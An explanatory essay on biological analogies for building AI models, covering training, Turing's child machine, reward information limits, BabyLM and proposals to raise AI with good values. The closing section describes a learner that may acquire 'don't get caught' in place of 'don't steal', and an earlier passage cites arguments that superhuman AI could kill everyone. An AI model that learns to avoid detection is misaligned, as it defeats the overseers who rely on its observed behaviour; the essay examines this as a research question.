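# Biological analogies for how AI systems are created and how they change

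## How AI models are made, and the biological processes they are compared with

People who study, build or criticise artificial intelligence often describe it in terms borrowed from biology. They compare training an AI model to evolution, animal breeding or childhood. They compare making one model from another to reproduction, and a system's changes to its own code to genetic engineering. Such comparisons date back at least to 1950, when the mathematician Alan Turing proposed building a machine like a child's mind and educating it. Most of them are used to predict what AI systems will be able to do, how soon, or what goals they will have. Used this way, an analogy is an argument that two things alike in some respects are also alike in another. Judging such an argument requires some knowledge of both the better-known thing, which philosophers call the source, and the other, which they call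 the target.

### From random numbers to a working model

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, is a neural network, a long series of arithmetic operations whose result depends on adjustable numbers called weights. Developers first choose an architecture, which determines the number of weights and how the arithmetic combines them. Nearly all developers use a variant of the transformer, a design from 2017. They then choose a learning rule and set the weights to random values, so the model's output is noise when training starts.

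The first and usually largest stage is pretraining. Developers cut a huge body of text into tokens (words or pieces of words). Given a run of tokens, the network computes a probability for every token that could come next. If *p* is the probability it assigned to the token that did come next, the error, or loss, is *L* = −log *p*. The loss is close to zero for a confident correct prediction and large for a confident wrong one. Gradient descent then computes, for every weight *w*, which small change would reduce the loss, and makes that change:

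$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here η is the size of the step. The computer repeats this over trillions of tokens.

Post-training turns the resulting text predictor into a model that answers questions and carries out tasks. Developers train it first on example answers, then on pairs of answers in which one is better than the other. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and rewarded behaviour becomes more likely.

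Most companies keep the details of how they train their models private. The Allen Institute for AI published nearly everything about its Olmo 3 models, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team made the version with 32 billion weights. The team pretrained the model on 5.5 trillion tokens. They then continued training in two parallel runs of 100 billion tokens each, using material chosen to improve mathematics, code and reasoning, and merged the two resulting models into one. Finally, they trained the merged model on another 100 billion tokens to help it handle long documents. These stages took about 47 days on up to 1,024 specialised chips, and post-training took about nine more. The team puts the cost at $2.75 million at rental prices. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a newer open model that went through the same stages in the same order.

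Researchers measure the size of such a job, called training compute, in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). A common rule of thumb is six FLOP per weight per token. For the main pretraining run of Olmo 3, that gives 6 × 32 billion weights × 5.5 trillion tokens, or about 10²⁴ FLOP.

The finished model is a file of numbers, and anyone who has the file can copy it exactly. They can also train it further on a smaller set of examples (fine-tuning), or use it as a teacher by training another model, the student, on its outputs (distillation). One model can descend from several others, as the smaller Olmo 3 models do. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), the reasoning version learned from about 2.3 million worked solutions written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The chat version started from the reasoning version's weights, taken partway through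 its post-training, and learned from examples that came partly from three OpenAI models. A chain of models, each made from the one before by further training, merging or distillation, is called a lineage. A developer can end a lineage by training the successor from new random weights and carrying over only data, code and experience.

### "Grown" and "built"

Developers do not write down how the model should add numbers or rhyme. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei repeats a saying of Chris Olah, his co-founder at the AI company Anthropic, that such systems are "grown more than they are built". Amodei compares a developer to someone growing a plant, who chooses the species, water, light and trellis but cannot foresee the plant's exact shape. The developer chooses the architecture, the broad type of data and the training algorithm. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI,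 made the same point in a remark that VentureBeat reported: "what we build is a process which builds the thing." The Harvard researcher Martin Wattenberg told Quanta Magazine (2025) that a person can water a tomato seed, weed around it and get a tomato plant without knowing how the plant works.

Critics of the industry also describe AI as grown. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI built by present methods would kill everyone. In *Why does gradient descent matter?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that the code engineers can read is only the machinery that grows the AI, and that an expert who understands this machinery may know very little about the AI it produces. Amodei starts from the same fact and concludes that companies should put far more work into interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks.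 Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that engineers have little ability to shape how an AI will behave. Describing AI as grown doesn't settle which conclusion is right, since growers of some plants and animals control the outcome rather well.

The picture also leaves out the skill and the many choices that go into making a model. According to another page of the same website, *"Obvious" Insights Take Time*, a programmer who just tried out gradient descent would soon hit an error, because making it work requires insights that can take decades to find. The Olmo 3 team developed new methods for selecting training text, built a test suite to guide decisions about that text, and ran each stage of post-training several times with different settings.

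The comparison is weakest when it treats the untrained network as a seed. A tomato seed contains a genome that makes the plant a tomato whatever the gardener does, and water carries no instructions. A network with random weights has no such genome, and almost everything specific about the finished model comes from the training data, which people selected and largely wrote.

In *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?*, the cognitive scientist Sean Trott suggests replacing the metaphor with a plain statement that engineers know what a language model is trained to do and how the training works, but don't always know why it becomes able to do other things, or how it does them. This claim is narrower than "nobody understands AI", and it is the one that matters for most of the biological comparisons.

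### Genomes, selection and learning

An organism's genome is its full set of DNA, a very long sequence written in four chemical letters: A, C, G and T. Genes are stretches of that sequence that affect how the body forms and works, mostly by specifying proteins. A mutation is a change in the sequence, often a copying error. Most mutations are harmful or have no noticeable effect.

Natural selection happens when organisms differ, offspring inherit some of the differences, and some of the inherited differences lead to more surviving offspring. Over generations, the genes behind those differences become more common. Biologists measure success by inclusive genetic fitness, which is how well an organism spreads copies of its genes, counting its effects on the reproduction of relatives. In selective breeding, people choose which organisms reproduce. The breeder may have a goal in mind but can still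 only select from the variation that arises.

Development turns a fertilised egg into an adult body. Within-lifetime learning is the learning an animal does between birth and death, largely by changing the strength of its synapses, the connections between nerve cells. The line between the two isn't sharp. A foal coordinates its legs within minutes of birth, as *Double-Scoring* (2026) notes, so evolution must have supplied most of that skill. Growing brains also produce far more synapses than they keep, and *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) treats this overproduction and pruning as a small Darwinian process inside a single animal.

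Reproduction passes on genes, about half from each parent in sexual species, but not what the parents learned. The child of two French speakers still has to learn French, because learned knowledge passes between generations through teaching and imitation. Gene editing lets a biologist change DNA at a chosen place instead of waiting for a useful mutation. It is often harder to know which change would produce a desired trait than to make the edit, because many traits depend on thousands of genes with small effects.

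The sizes of genomes, brains and AI models limit which of their parts can correspond in an analogy. One copy of the human genome has about 3.1 billion letters. Each letter is one of four, so it needs only two bits, and the whole sequence fits in a little under 800 megabytes. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's figure of "three gigabytes", from an interview with the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, is right for a text file with one byte per letter (Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*). An adult human brain has very roughly 100 trillion synapses, and some estimates are several times higher. Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released for free download in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights (Lv, 2026, in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*).

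| | Count | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| Human genome (one copy) | 3.1 billion letters | about 0.8 gigabytes |
| Weights of Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | about 2,800 gigabytes at one byte per weight |
| Synapses in a human brain | roughly 100 trillion | unknown |

The genome therefore has about one bit for every 16,000 synapses, which is too little to list the adult brain's connections. It can contain rules for growing a brain and for how the brain changes with experience. A model's weights, by contrast, are the finished network, so they correspond to the grown brain rather than to the genome.

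### Is training like evolution, like a lifetime, or like both?

Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, calls pretraining "crappy evolution" because animals are born with a great deal built in, and pretraining is the practical way to give a network a comparable starting point before reinforcement learning begins. Patel objected that evolution gives an animal an algorithm for finding knowledge, while pretraining gives a model the knowledge. Karpathy partly agreed, but replied that as the network picks up facts, it also forms internal circuits that let it learn from the text it is given. Researchers call this ability in-context learning. The model picks up a pattern from the current conversation without any change to its weights.

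In Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (February 2026), Amodei places pretraining and reinforcement learning somewhere between human evolution and human learning, and in-context learning somewhere between long-term and short-term human learning. *Leveraging Dale's Principle as an Inductive Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) suggests that training may compress evolutionary selection, development and learning from experience into a single process, but calls the analogy "only conceptual". *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* describes a network's random starting weights as an abundance of variation from which training selects.

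Scott Alexander separates the levels of the analogy most carefully, in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, a February 2026 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He compares the AI company to evolution, and next-token prediction to learning over a lifetime.

| Mapping | Counterpart of evolution | Counterpart of lifetime learning | Where it strains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training as evolution (Karpathy, to Patel) | Pretraining | Later training and in-context learning | The genome is far too small to hold knowledge the way weights do |
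| Training as a lifetime (Alexander) | The company's design work | Next-token prediction | A newborn's brain has inherited wiring; a new network has random weights |
| In between (Amodei, to Patel) | No exact match | No exact match | So loose that it excludes little |
| Both at once (*Leveraging Dale's Principle*) | Part of training | Another part of training | Nothing marks where one part ends |
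| Selection inside one brain (*Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*) | None; the parallel is with pruning | Training | Gradient descent adjusts weights as well as favouring some of them |

Alexander argues that people confuse levels when they say a language model is "just a next-token predictor" and so cannot really think. At the outermost level, evolution shaped the human genome for survival and reproduction, and AI companies designed the models for profit. Neither could specify everything in advance, so both produced systems that learn. The next level is the learning itself. Alexander draws on predictive coding, the neuroscience theory that the brain constantly predicts its next sensory input and adjusts its synapses when it is wrong. He calls this a very close, though not exact, analogue of predicting the next token. The third level is the models of the world that learning produces,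 such as knowing that tigers pounce. The lowest level is the strange machinery that carries them out.

Alexander argues that training a model to predict tokens does not show that its internal workings consist of thoughts about which token is likely. Evolution shaped people to reproduce, and learning shaped their brains to predict sensations, yet a person doing a sum is thinking about the arithmetic, not about reproduction or predictions. He admits that the popular form of this argument, which compares reproduction with token prediction, is "slightly off", because it pairs the outer level of the human case (evolution) with the inner level of the AI case (training).

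### When an analogy supports its conclusion

A similarity between two things does not by itself justify inferring that they are alike in other ways. *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), the philosopher Paul Bartha's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, repeats an example from Peter Achinstein. "Has the same colour as", said of swans, has the same logical properties as "is congruent with", said of line segments. Swans of the same colour gather in groups, but nobody should infer that congruent line segments do, because the shared logical properties have nothing to do with the flocking.

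In a 1966 account that shaped the modern debate, Mary Hesse separated the horizontal relations in an analogy (the similarities between source and target) from the vertical ones (the connections among features within each). She required the vertical relations to be causal, meaning that the shared features must tend to cause the further feature being inferred, at least in the source. She also required that the target not be known to lack any essential property or cause found in the source. Physicists once modelled heat on a flowing fluid, and by Hesse's standard that analogy became unacceptable once they found that heat, unlike the fluid, is not conserved.

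Bartha thinks both requirements are on the right track but too strict. Benjamin Franklin predicted that metal points would attract lightning because lightning resembled laboratory electricity in a dozen other ways, though he knew of no cause linking those similarities to the attraction. What counts as essential also depends on the conclusion someone wants to draw. Bartha's own account has two conditions. The first, prior association, requires a clear connection in the source between the known similarities and the further feature. The second, potential for generalization, requires reason to think the same kind of connection could hold in the target, with no known critical difference that would break it. In comparisons between AI and living things, which nearly all concern causes, an analogy supports a conclusion only if the shared features are the ones that produce the result in the source.

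Alexander's argument holds. People can do arithmetic without thinking about reproduction because natural selection acts on what a brain does and leaves open how the brain does it. Gradient descent has the same property, since it changes weights only according to their effect on the loss. Alexander concedes mixing up two levels, but this does not weaken the argument, because the property holds at both. Alexander also cites direct evidence from work at Anthropic on how Claude predicts where a line of text will break, a literal case of token prediction. The researchers found that the model tracks its position in the line along helical curves in a six-dimensional space and compares quantities by rotating those curves, although the training objective does not specify helices.

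The same comparison gives much less support to larger conclusions. A reader commenting on Astral Codex Ten agreed that people and models both predict the next token, but only in "a very limited sense", because people also have motives for what they say and evaluate it before saying it. Whether a model has anything comparable depends on its post-training as well as on token prediction, and Alexander's argument doesn't address that.

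Amodei's mapping is harder to judge. He uses it to explain why models need trillions of tokens when people hear far fewer words. He argues that people inherit a brain that evolution has already shaped, while a model starts from random weights, so its training also has to supply some of what evolution gave people. This explanation assumes that inherited structure is what lets children learn from so little, which is probably true, at least in part. But that inheritance fits in under a gigabyte. If most of it is a better way of learning, as Patel suggests, more text makes up for its absence only to the extent that pretraining gives the model a comparable way of learning. Amodei thinks it does, and points to how well models adapt to material within a long context. Patel asked why, in that case, companies are still paying to build practice environments that teach models to use Slack.

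## Turing's plan to build a child and educate it

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) described the imitation game, now better known as the Turing test, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He predicted that in about fifty years a computer could play well enough that the average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of getting it right after five minutes. Most of the paper answers objections to the idea of thinking machines. In the last section, Turing considers how to make one and proposes building a child machine and educating it.

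### Three thousand years of programming

Turing thought the problem was mainly one of programming. He guessed that a machine would need about 10⁹ binary digits of storage to play the game well. That is half the capacity he gave for the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, and less than even the lowest estimate he quoted for the brain (10¹⁰). He produced about a thousand digits of program a day himself, which gives:

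$$\frac{10^9 \text{ digits}}{10^3 \text{ digits per worker per day}} = 10^6 \text{ worker-days} \approx 60 \text{ workers} \times 50 \text{ years} \times 333 \text{ days}$$

Sixty people could finish writing the program in fifty years, with about a month off each year, but only "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket", so Turing wanted a quicker method.

Turing asked how an adult mind gets into the state it is in. He named three components: its initial state at birth, its education, and other experience that isn't education. A programmer could try to write only the initial state and leave the rest to teaching. Turing hoped the initial state would be simple. He compared a child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and assumed as a first approximation that educating the machine would take about as much work as educating a human child. He was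 thinking of knowledge and skill, but others have since hoped that an upbringing could also give an AI good values.

Turing's plan to write a simple program and have it learn the rest describes present practice well. The code that defines and trains a transformer is tiny compared with the finished model. His size estimate of 10⁹ binary digits was low by present standards. At one byte per weight, Kimi K3 takes up about 22,000 times as much storage, although a five-minute chat surely needs much less than Kimi K3 uses.

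Turing's three components also fit modern training. The architecture and the random starting weights are the initial state. Post-training resembles education, since developers choose the lessons and mark the answers. Pretraining is closer to "other experience", because hardly anyone wrote the text in order to teach a machine. Turing said almost nothing about this component beyond naming it, but pretraining supplies most of a language model's knowledge.

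### The experimenter in place of evolution

Turing didn't expect to find a good child machine at the first attempt. He proposed teaching one, seeing how well it learned, and then trying another. He noted that this resembles evolution and set out what corresponds to what:

| Building a child machine | Evolution |
|---|---|
| Structure of the child machine | Hereditary material |
| Changes to the child machine | Mutation |
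| Judgment of the experimenter | Natural selection |

In Turing's plan, evolution corresponds to the design work, and each machine learns during its own lifetime. Scott Alexander made the same distinction in 2026.

Turing gave two reasons to expect the experimenter to be faster than evolution. First, survival of the fittest is a slow way to measure an advantage, and an intelligent experimenter can judge a design without waiting for generations of organisms to live and die. Second, evolution relies on random mutations, but an experimenter who traces the cause of a weakness "can probably think of the kind of mutation which will improve it".

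Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, give a small example of such a directed mutation, for a weakness that was easier to trace than most. They attached an adapter, a small set of trainable weights, to networks whose own weights stayed fixed, and measured how much random text the adapter could memorise. It stored 2.80 bits per trainable weight on a pretrained network but only 0.71 on a network with random weights. They traced the shortfall to the fixed scale of the random network's outputs, which kept it from giving any token a probability above about 2%. When they added one adjustable number to rescale the outputs, storage rose to 3.23 bits per trainable weight.

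Turing wrote that a learning machine's teacher "will often be very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to predict the pupil's behaviour to some extent. He expected this ignorance to be greatest late in the education of a machine whose basic design was well tried. In ordinary computing, by contrast, the programmer wants a clear picture of the machine's state at every step. People now make much the same point when they say that AI is grown, but Turing was more careful than most because he distinguished understanding the inside of a machine from predicting what it will do.

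### *Casabianca*, one blow at a time

Turing defined reward and punishment without assuming that the machine feels anything. A punishment signal makes the events just before it less likely to happen again, and a reward signal makes them more likely. Reinforcement learning still works on this principle. Turing had taught one such machine "a few things", but he considered his method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success.

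Turing thought rewards and punishments could be only part of teaching, because they carry so little information. If the teacher has no other way to communicate, the amount of information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the total number of rewards and punishments. He gave the example of learning to recite the poem *Casabianca*. A child who could discover the text only by asking yes-or-no questions, and who received a blow for every "no", would be very sore by the time he had learned it.

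We can make a rough estimate of how many blows the pupil would receive. The poem has about a thousand letters. A yes-or-no answer can at best halve the remaining possibilities, so identifying one letter out of 26 takes log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7 halvings. A pupil who knew no English would therefore need nearly 5,000 questions and would receive a blow for about half of them. A pupil who could already guess how English sentences continue would need far fewer questions.

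Information theory gives the exact limit. If a pupil succeeds with probability *p*, a reward that marks only success or failure carries on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) gives values for a model that attempts the same problem eight times. If it succeeds four times, each reward carries 1 bit, and if it succeeds only once, about 0.54. A model that always fails learns nothing from its rewards.

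This matters for modern models because an attempt, or episode, can be very long. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) puts the information available in pretraining at about 3 bits per token for most of the run. A reasoning episode of 10,000 tokens with one reward at the end offers at most 0.0001 bits per token, and a million-token episode offers at most a hundredth of that.

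The totals differ just as much. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* counts 5.3 million episodes in the reinforcement learning of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese reasoning model, so its rewards carried at most 5.3 million bits, or about two-thirds of a megabyte. At 3 bits per token, the main pretraining run of Olmo 3 provided about 16 trillion bits, some three million times as many. Both figures are upper limits, and a model may learn much less.

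Tan and colleagues also ran an experiment that comes close to Turing's example. They trained a small language model to answer questions, including some whose answers were random codes that it could learn only from training. In one version of the training, the model was shown the answers, and in the other, it made eight guesses at each question and got a reward for each correct one. The model that was shown the answers stored 92% of the information in the two-digit codes and 60% of that in the eight-digit ones. The model trained with rewards stored none of either. Even for a two-digit code that appeared 64 times in the training data, it made 1,536 guesses and was right at most ten times. It never guessed an eight-digit code correctly.

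Rewards did much better at three-digit addition, where the model was right 77% of the time before training and about 94% after training with either method. When the model already produces an answer often, a reward strengthens the whole answer at once. Turing's limit applies to what the teacher adds, and a pupil that already knows a lot may need little from the teacher.

Reinforcement learning can work well even though it gives a model little information. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used it to adjust 13 numbers, 208 bits in all, in a model with about 7 billion weights. The model's score on school mathematics problems rose from 76% to 91%, while supervised training of the same 13 numbers reached only 83%. The model must have had nearly all of the skill beforehand, and Morris and colleagues note that it may have seen similar problems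 in pretraining. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) suggests that reinforcement learning does better because a reward's few bits are all about success at the task, while most of the bits in text have little to do with any one task. The post also concludes that rewards could not teach a model language from scratch, which is close to what Turing thought about *Casabianca*.

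Turing's remedy was to give the machine other, "unemotional" channels of communication. The teacher would use rewards to train it to obey orders in some symbolic language, then send orders through these channels. This would greatly reduce the number of rewards needed.

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, built something similar for programming tasks. The usual method trains the model only on whether its program passed the tests. Their method also uses the error message, for instance that line 73 divides by zero. The model rereads its attempt alongside the message, and wherever the message changes the probability it gives to a token, training moves its original probability towards the new one. On a set of competitive programming problems, the model scored 48.8%, against 41.2% for the usual method, and it matched the usual method's final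 score after a quarter as many attempts. The gains were larger for larger models, which are better at using such messages.

Turing's child machine also had to understand a language before orders could help teach it. Turing suggested that a machine with good sense organs might learn English as a child does, from a teacher who points things out and names them. He did not foresee that a machine could learn English by predicting trillions of words that were not addressed to it.

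### The words a child hears

Turing's guess that the education would take about as much work as a child's is hard to test, because "work" could mean several things. A machine's education takes much less calendar time than a child's; Olmo 3, for example, went from random weights to its final version in about 56 days. Nobody can say how much of the labour behind the training text counts as teaching, since its writers mostly had other purposes. Some forecasters have compared the computing done in a human lifetime with that used in training. The amount of language is the easiest thing to compare, and by that measure Turing's guess was too low by a factor of more than ten thousand.

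*Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026) reports that children hear between 100,000 and a million words a month, and at most 30 to 40 million by the age of three. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) gives a figure of about 350 million words encountered by college age. Olmo 3's main pretraining run used roughly 16,000 times that number of tokens.

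*Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) converts the size of training sets into years of childhood, counting 30,000 words a day and treating each token as a word. The table extends the conversion to two larger models, Olmo 3 and DeepMind's Chinchilla. BabyLM, a research competition, uses Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion training words as a point of comparison.

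| Training text | Size | Equivalent in childhood |
|---|---|---|
| BabyLM, smaller set | 10 million | 1 year |
| BabyLM, larger set | 100 million | 9 years |
| GPT-2 | about 8 billion | 730 years |
| Chinchilla | 1.4 trillion | about 130,000 years |
| Olmo 3, main pretraining run | 5.5 trillion | about 500,000 years |

The comparison is not entirely fair to the models. A token is often only part of a word, so the gap is somewhat smaller than it looks. More importantly, a child hears "cup" while looking at one, holding it and wanting what is inside, while a text model gets only the word. If Amodei is right about inherited brains, a child's brain also starts with more mechanism than Turing hoped. The models also learn far more facts than any child, and much of their training text goes toward those extra facts.

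Differences in how children and models learn may also matter. The word-learning study compared how vocabulary grows with the amount of language heard or read. Children learned more new words from each additional stretch of language as they grew, but the models did not speed up in this way, even those trained on speech addressed to children. The study proposes this increasingly efficient learning as one possible explanation of the gap, but doesn't settle whether children inherit the ability to speed up or learn it from experience.

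### Training on a child's share of words

Since 2023, the BabyLM competition has tested how much a language model can learn from about as many words as a child encounters. Entrants train a model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in the smaller track. They may collect their own text or use the organisers' collection, which contains transcribed speech to children, conversations, film subtitles, children's stories and Simple English Wikipedia. Since 2025, models on the leaderboard may be trained on no more than ten times their word limit in total, counting repeats, which usually means ten passes over the text. In *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) justify this cap partly by arguing that children don't hear everything repeated hundreds of times.

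One test, BLiMP, pairs a grammatical sentence with an ungrammatical one and checks which the model assigns the higher probability. EWoK does something similar for basic knowledge of the world. Other tests check whether the model can keep track of what is in which box, or compare the order in which it learns words with the order in which children do.

Language models can learn grammar from surprisingly little text. In *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) report that some entries limited to 100 million words came close to a Llama model with 70 billion weights on BLiMP, a grammar benchmark. These models still fell short of people on a set of language-understanding tasks, and another study in the same round found them well behind children at judging what a speaker means beyond the literal words. They also never properly acquired in-context learning.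 Earlier research found that the internal circuits for it appear only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens.

Results from 2026 show the same split between grammar and knowledge. In a July snapshot of the 10-million-word leaderboard, given in *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026), a model with only 12 million weights scored 71% on BLiMP, while the organisers' GPT-2 baseline, ten times larger, scored 65%. On EWoK, where guessing gives 50%, the smaller model scored 49% and the baseline 51%. With 100 million words, one of the models in *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) had the best EWoK score at the time, 59.5%, and beat the GPT-2 baseline on eight of nine benchmarks. *Baby Scale* (2026) trained models on transcripts of what individual children heard from six months to three years of age, and again found better progress on grammar than on meaning and world knowledge.

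The obvious explanation is that children learn about the world mostly by seeing it and acting in it. If so, pictures should help the models, but no BabyLM entry trained on images and text has yet beaten the organisers' baselines. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because few teams have tried and the preprocessed images the organisers supplied may have limited the models' performance.

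Many BabyLM teams have also put the text in order from easy to hard, as a school would. This was the most popular approach in 2025, as in the two previous rounds, but the best results came from changes to the architecture or to what the model had to predict.

The other idea was to give the student model a teacher. In the winning entry to a 2025 track on this approach, a larger model rated the student's story endings for coherence, readability and creativity, and the student learned from the ratings. The student averaged 54.4 on the language tasks, while a GPT-2 model trained on plain text got 55.4 and the best plain-text baseline got 63.0. Turing's argument suggests that ratings alone would teach a student little. Rewritten sentences carry much more information, but the organisers' own baseline, in which the teacher rewrote the student's sentences, did no better, at 54.1. Charpentier and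 colleagues concluded that learning from a teacher model is "not currently as effective as simply pretraining on natural language corpora".

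## Raising an AI to have good values

Several researchers and writers have proposed raising an AI, as Turing planned to do with his child machine, so that it will have good values. They argue that people already know how to produce intelligent, independent beings who mostly share their elders' values, because parents do it in every generation.

The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik, in *A Very Human Answer to One of AI's Deepest Dilemmas*, applies this idea to the alignment problem, or how to make an AI's goals agree with human ones. She sees two difficulties with the obvious solution, which is to build a machine that works out what people want and helps them get it. People often want conflicting things, as she does when she would rather write her column but finds it hard to stop scrolling. A truly intelligent system would also have to revise its goals when the world changes, which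 a machine built only to serve could not do. Caregivers deal with both. They pass on the values of earlier generations, but they also give children a protected period in which to experiment, and children may end up rejecting some of what they were taught.

Gopnik distinguishes care from a contract, in which each side gives up something to get something. A carer's interests expand to include those of the child, who may have nothing to offer in return. If autonomous AI ever arrives, she thinks people will have to care for it in this way and help it form its own goals, but she doesn't say how. She also credits the success of human upbringing to abilities on both sides, such as the caregiver's ability to teach and the child's ability to work out what other people are thinking. She doesn't explain how an AI would get the child's abilities.

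In *Raising an AI Teenager*, the philosopher Catherine Stinson discusses Ted Chiang's novella *The Lifecycle of Software Objects*, in which people bring up digital creatures from infancy to adolescence. She suggests that people who have parented an AI well should at some point trust it to make its own decisions instead of trying to control it. But she thinks such an AI would need rich experience of objects and people, which no amount of text can replace.

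In *An Excerpt from Raising AI*, the preface to his 2025 book, the computer scientist De Kai treats everyone as a parent of AI. The algorithms behind social media and search learn from what people do and then amplify it, so he asks readers to act as "parental guardians and role models". In an interview with Georgetown University, he said that these "artificial children" had been by far the most powerful influencers in society for 20 years.

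*Raising AI by Lowering Expectations*, a 2026 review of the book, accepts the comparison to parenting but objects to treating users as the parents. It argues that being copied doesn't make someone a parent, since children also copy their classmates and neighbours. A parent takes responsibility for a child and controls its early surroundings, and users of an AI system can do neither. Someone who clicks on more varied videos changes their own feed but hardly affects the algorithm. The review compares research scientists to evolution, because they determine what kinds of mind are possible, and the engineers who train a model to its early parents. Companies that deploy the model are later parents, users are the surrounding community, and regulators are child protective services.

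According to Foreword Reviews, *Raising AI* is a call for corporations as well as citizens to do the parenting, so the criticism may be a little unfair. The criticism is right about who has access, though, especially for chatbots, because their weights stay the same while people talk to them, whereas a recommendation algorithm keeps learning from its users.

### Rewriting what the model reads

Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025), in *From Model Training to Model Raising*, make the most specific proposal. They object to the usual order of training, in which a model gains most of its abilities in pretraining and developers work on its values afterwards. They compare the result to "lipstick on a pig", because a clever prompt or some further training can remove the added values and leave the abilities intact. They want to make values and abilities hard to separate by changing the pretraining text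 in five ways.

| | Ordinary pretraining | "Model raising" |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | Text by many authors, without framing | A single "I" reads or observes everything |
| Context | Facts appear on their own | Facts appear within an experience, such as a lesson from a kind grandfather |
| Social life | The text records other people's conversations | The "I" takes part as a student, friend or relative |
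| Order | Random | From simple to complex |
| Values | Developers work on them after pretraining | The text expresses them from the first token |

In the simplest version, the "I" would say that it is starting to read *Moby-Dick*, and the book's text would follow. A more ambitious version would turn an encyclopedia article on forestry into a conversation about trees and stewardship. To learn about honesty, the model would first read simple definitions, then historical cases of corruption, and only later hard dilemmas in journalism, medicine and law. Aydin and colleagues expect the "I" to become the model's default character and to connect the model's knowledge to its values.

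Existing models would do the rewriting, and the compute required looks manageable. A model uses about 2 FLOP per weight to read a token and another 2 to write one, compared with 6 to train on it. If a model the size of Olmo 3 rewrote all 5.5 trillion tokens of Olmo 3's main pretraining run at the same length, it would use about two-thirds as much compute as the run did. The new model would take its values from the model that did the rewriting, and models can pass on traits that their developers did not intend.

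Aydin and colleagues also acknowledge that developers would have to choose the values before training begins, and that customers could not easily adapt the finished model to very different purposes. They ran no experiments to test the five changes, some of which look more promising than others. Many BabyLM teams arranged their text from easy to hard and gained little, although they were measuring language ability rather than values. Framing the text as one reader's experience also doesn't remove its contents, so to predict Captain Ahab's lines, the model still has to learn how a man bent on revenge talks.

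### The detached lever fallacy

In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that raising an AI in a loving family would not make it kind. He called the mistake the detached lever fallacy, after a science-fiction episode someone had described to him. In the episode, the heroes capture an alien ship that can pass through asteroids. They take a lever from its bridge back to their own ship, which can then pass through asteroids too. In reality, the lever would do nothing there, because the machinery it controlled would still be on the alien ship.

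Yudkowsky's argument starts with animals that grow thick fur in cold weather. An animal that always has thick fur needs only the genes for growing it, while an animal that grows it in response to cold also needs a way to sense temperature and a link from the sensor to the fur. A trait that responds to the environment therefore takes more inherited machinery than a fixed one. People tend to credit the cold for the fur and overlook this machinery, because it is hidden and always there, while the weather is visible and changes.

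Yudkowsky thinks moral upbringing works the same way. Natural selection gave people tendencies to return kindness for kindness and hatred for hatred, and to test what they can get away with. Parents succeed by activating these tendencies. A lizard sent to college would learn nothing, because it lacks the machinery for absorbing a culture. Children also don't simply copy what they find around them. His examples are children who hear a makeshift mixture of languages and turn it into a creole, a language with full grammar, and Soviet children who did not grow up into the selfless citizens the state wanted.

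An AI does not inherit the traits that make human children respond to kind parenting. It has only the traits it is created with, so kind parenting would have nothing to act on. An AI that wanted only to make paperclips would still want only that after a happy childhood. Yudkowsky added that it would be easier to program an AI to be nice unconditionally than to program it to become nice if its parents were kind but strict, so anyone who could not do the first should not count on doing the second.

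This is the right kind of objection by Mary Hesse's standard, because it identifies a cause in the analogy's source that is missing from its target. The fur example is sound, but the other two are weaker. Linguists disagree about how much of a creole's grammar comes from children, and the Soviet failure has many possible explanations.

The economist Robin Hanson asked whether Yudkowsky would at least agree that the state of a grown AI depends on the environment in which it was raised. Yudkowsky agreed, but added that the way programmers had built the young AI would determine *how* it depends on the environment. By this answer, upbringing can still be useful, but nobody can predict its effect without knowing what the AI is like at the start of it.

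### "Don't steal" and "don't get caught"

In a 2022 conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky, Scott Alexander described a child who is punished for stealing. The child could learn "don't steal" or "don't get caught stealing", and most children learn at least some of the first. He asked why an AI would not do the same.

The two rules lead to different behaviour only when a theft would go unnoticed. If the teacher catches every theft during training, a learner gets the same rewards whichever rule it follows, so which rule it learns must depend on something about the learner. Yudkowsky said that in children, this is a set of inherited parts from which a conscience can be assembled.

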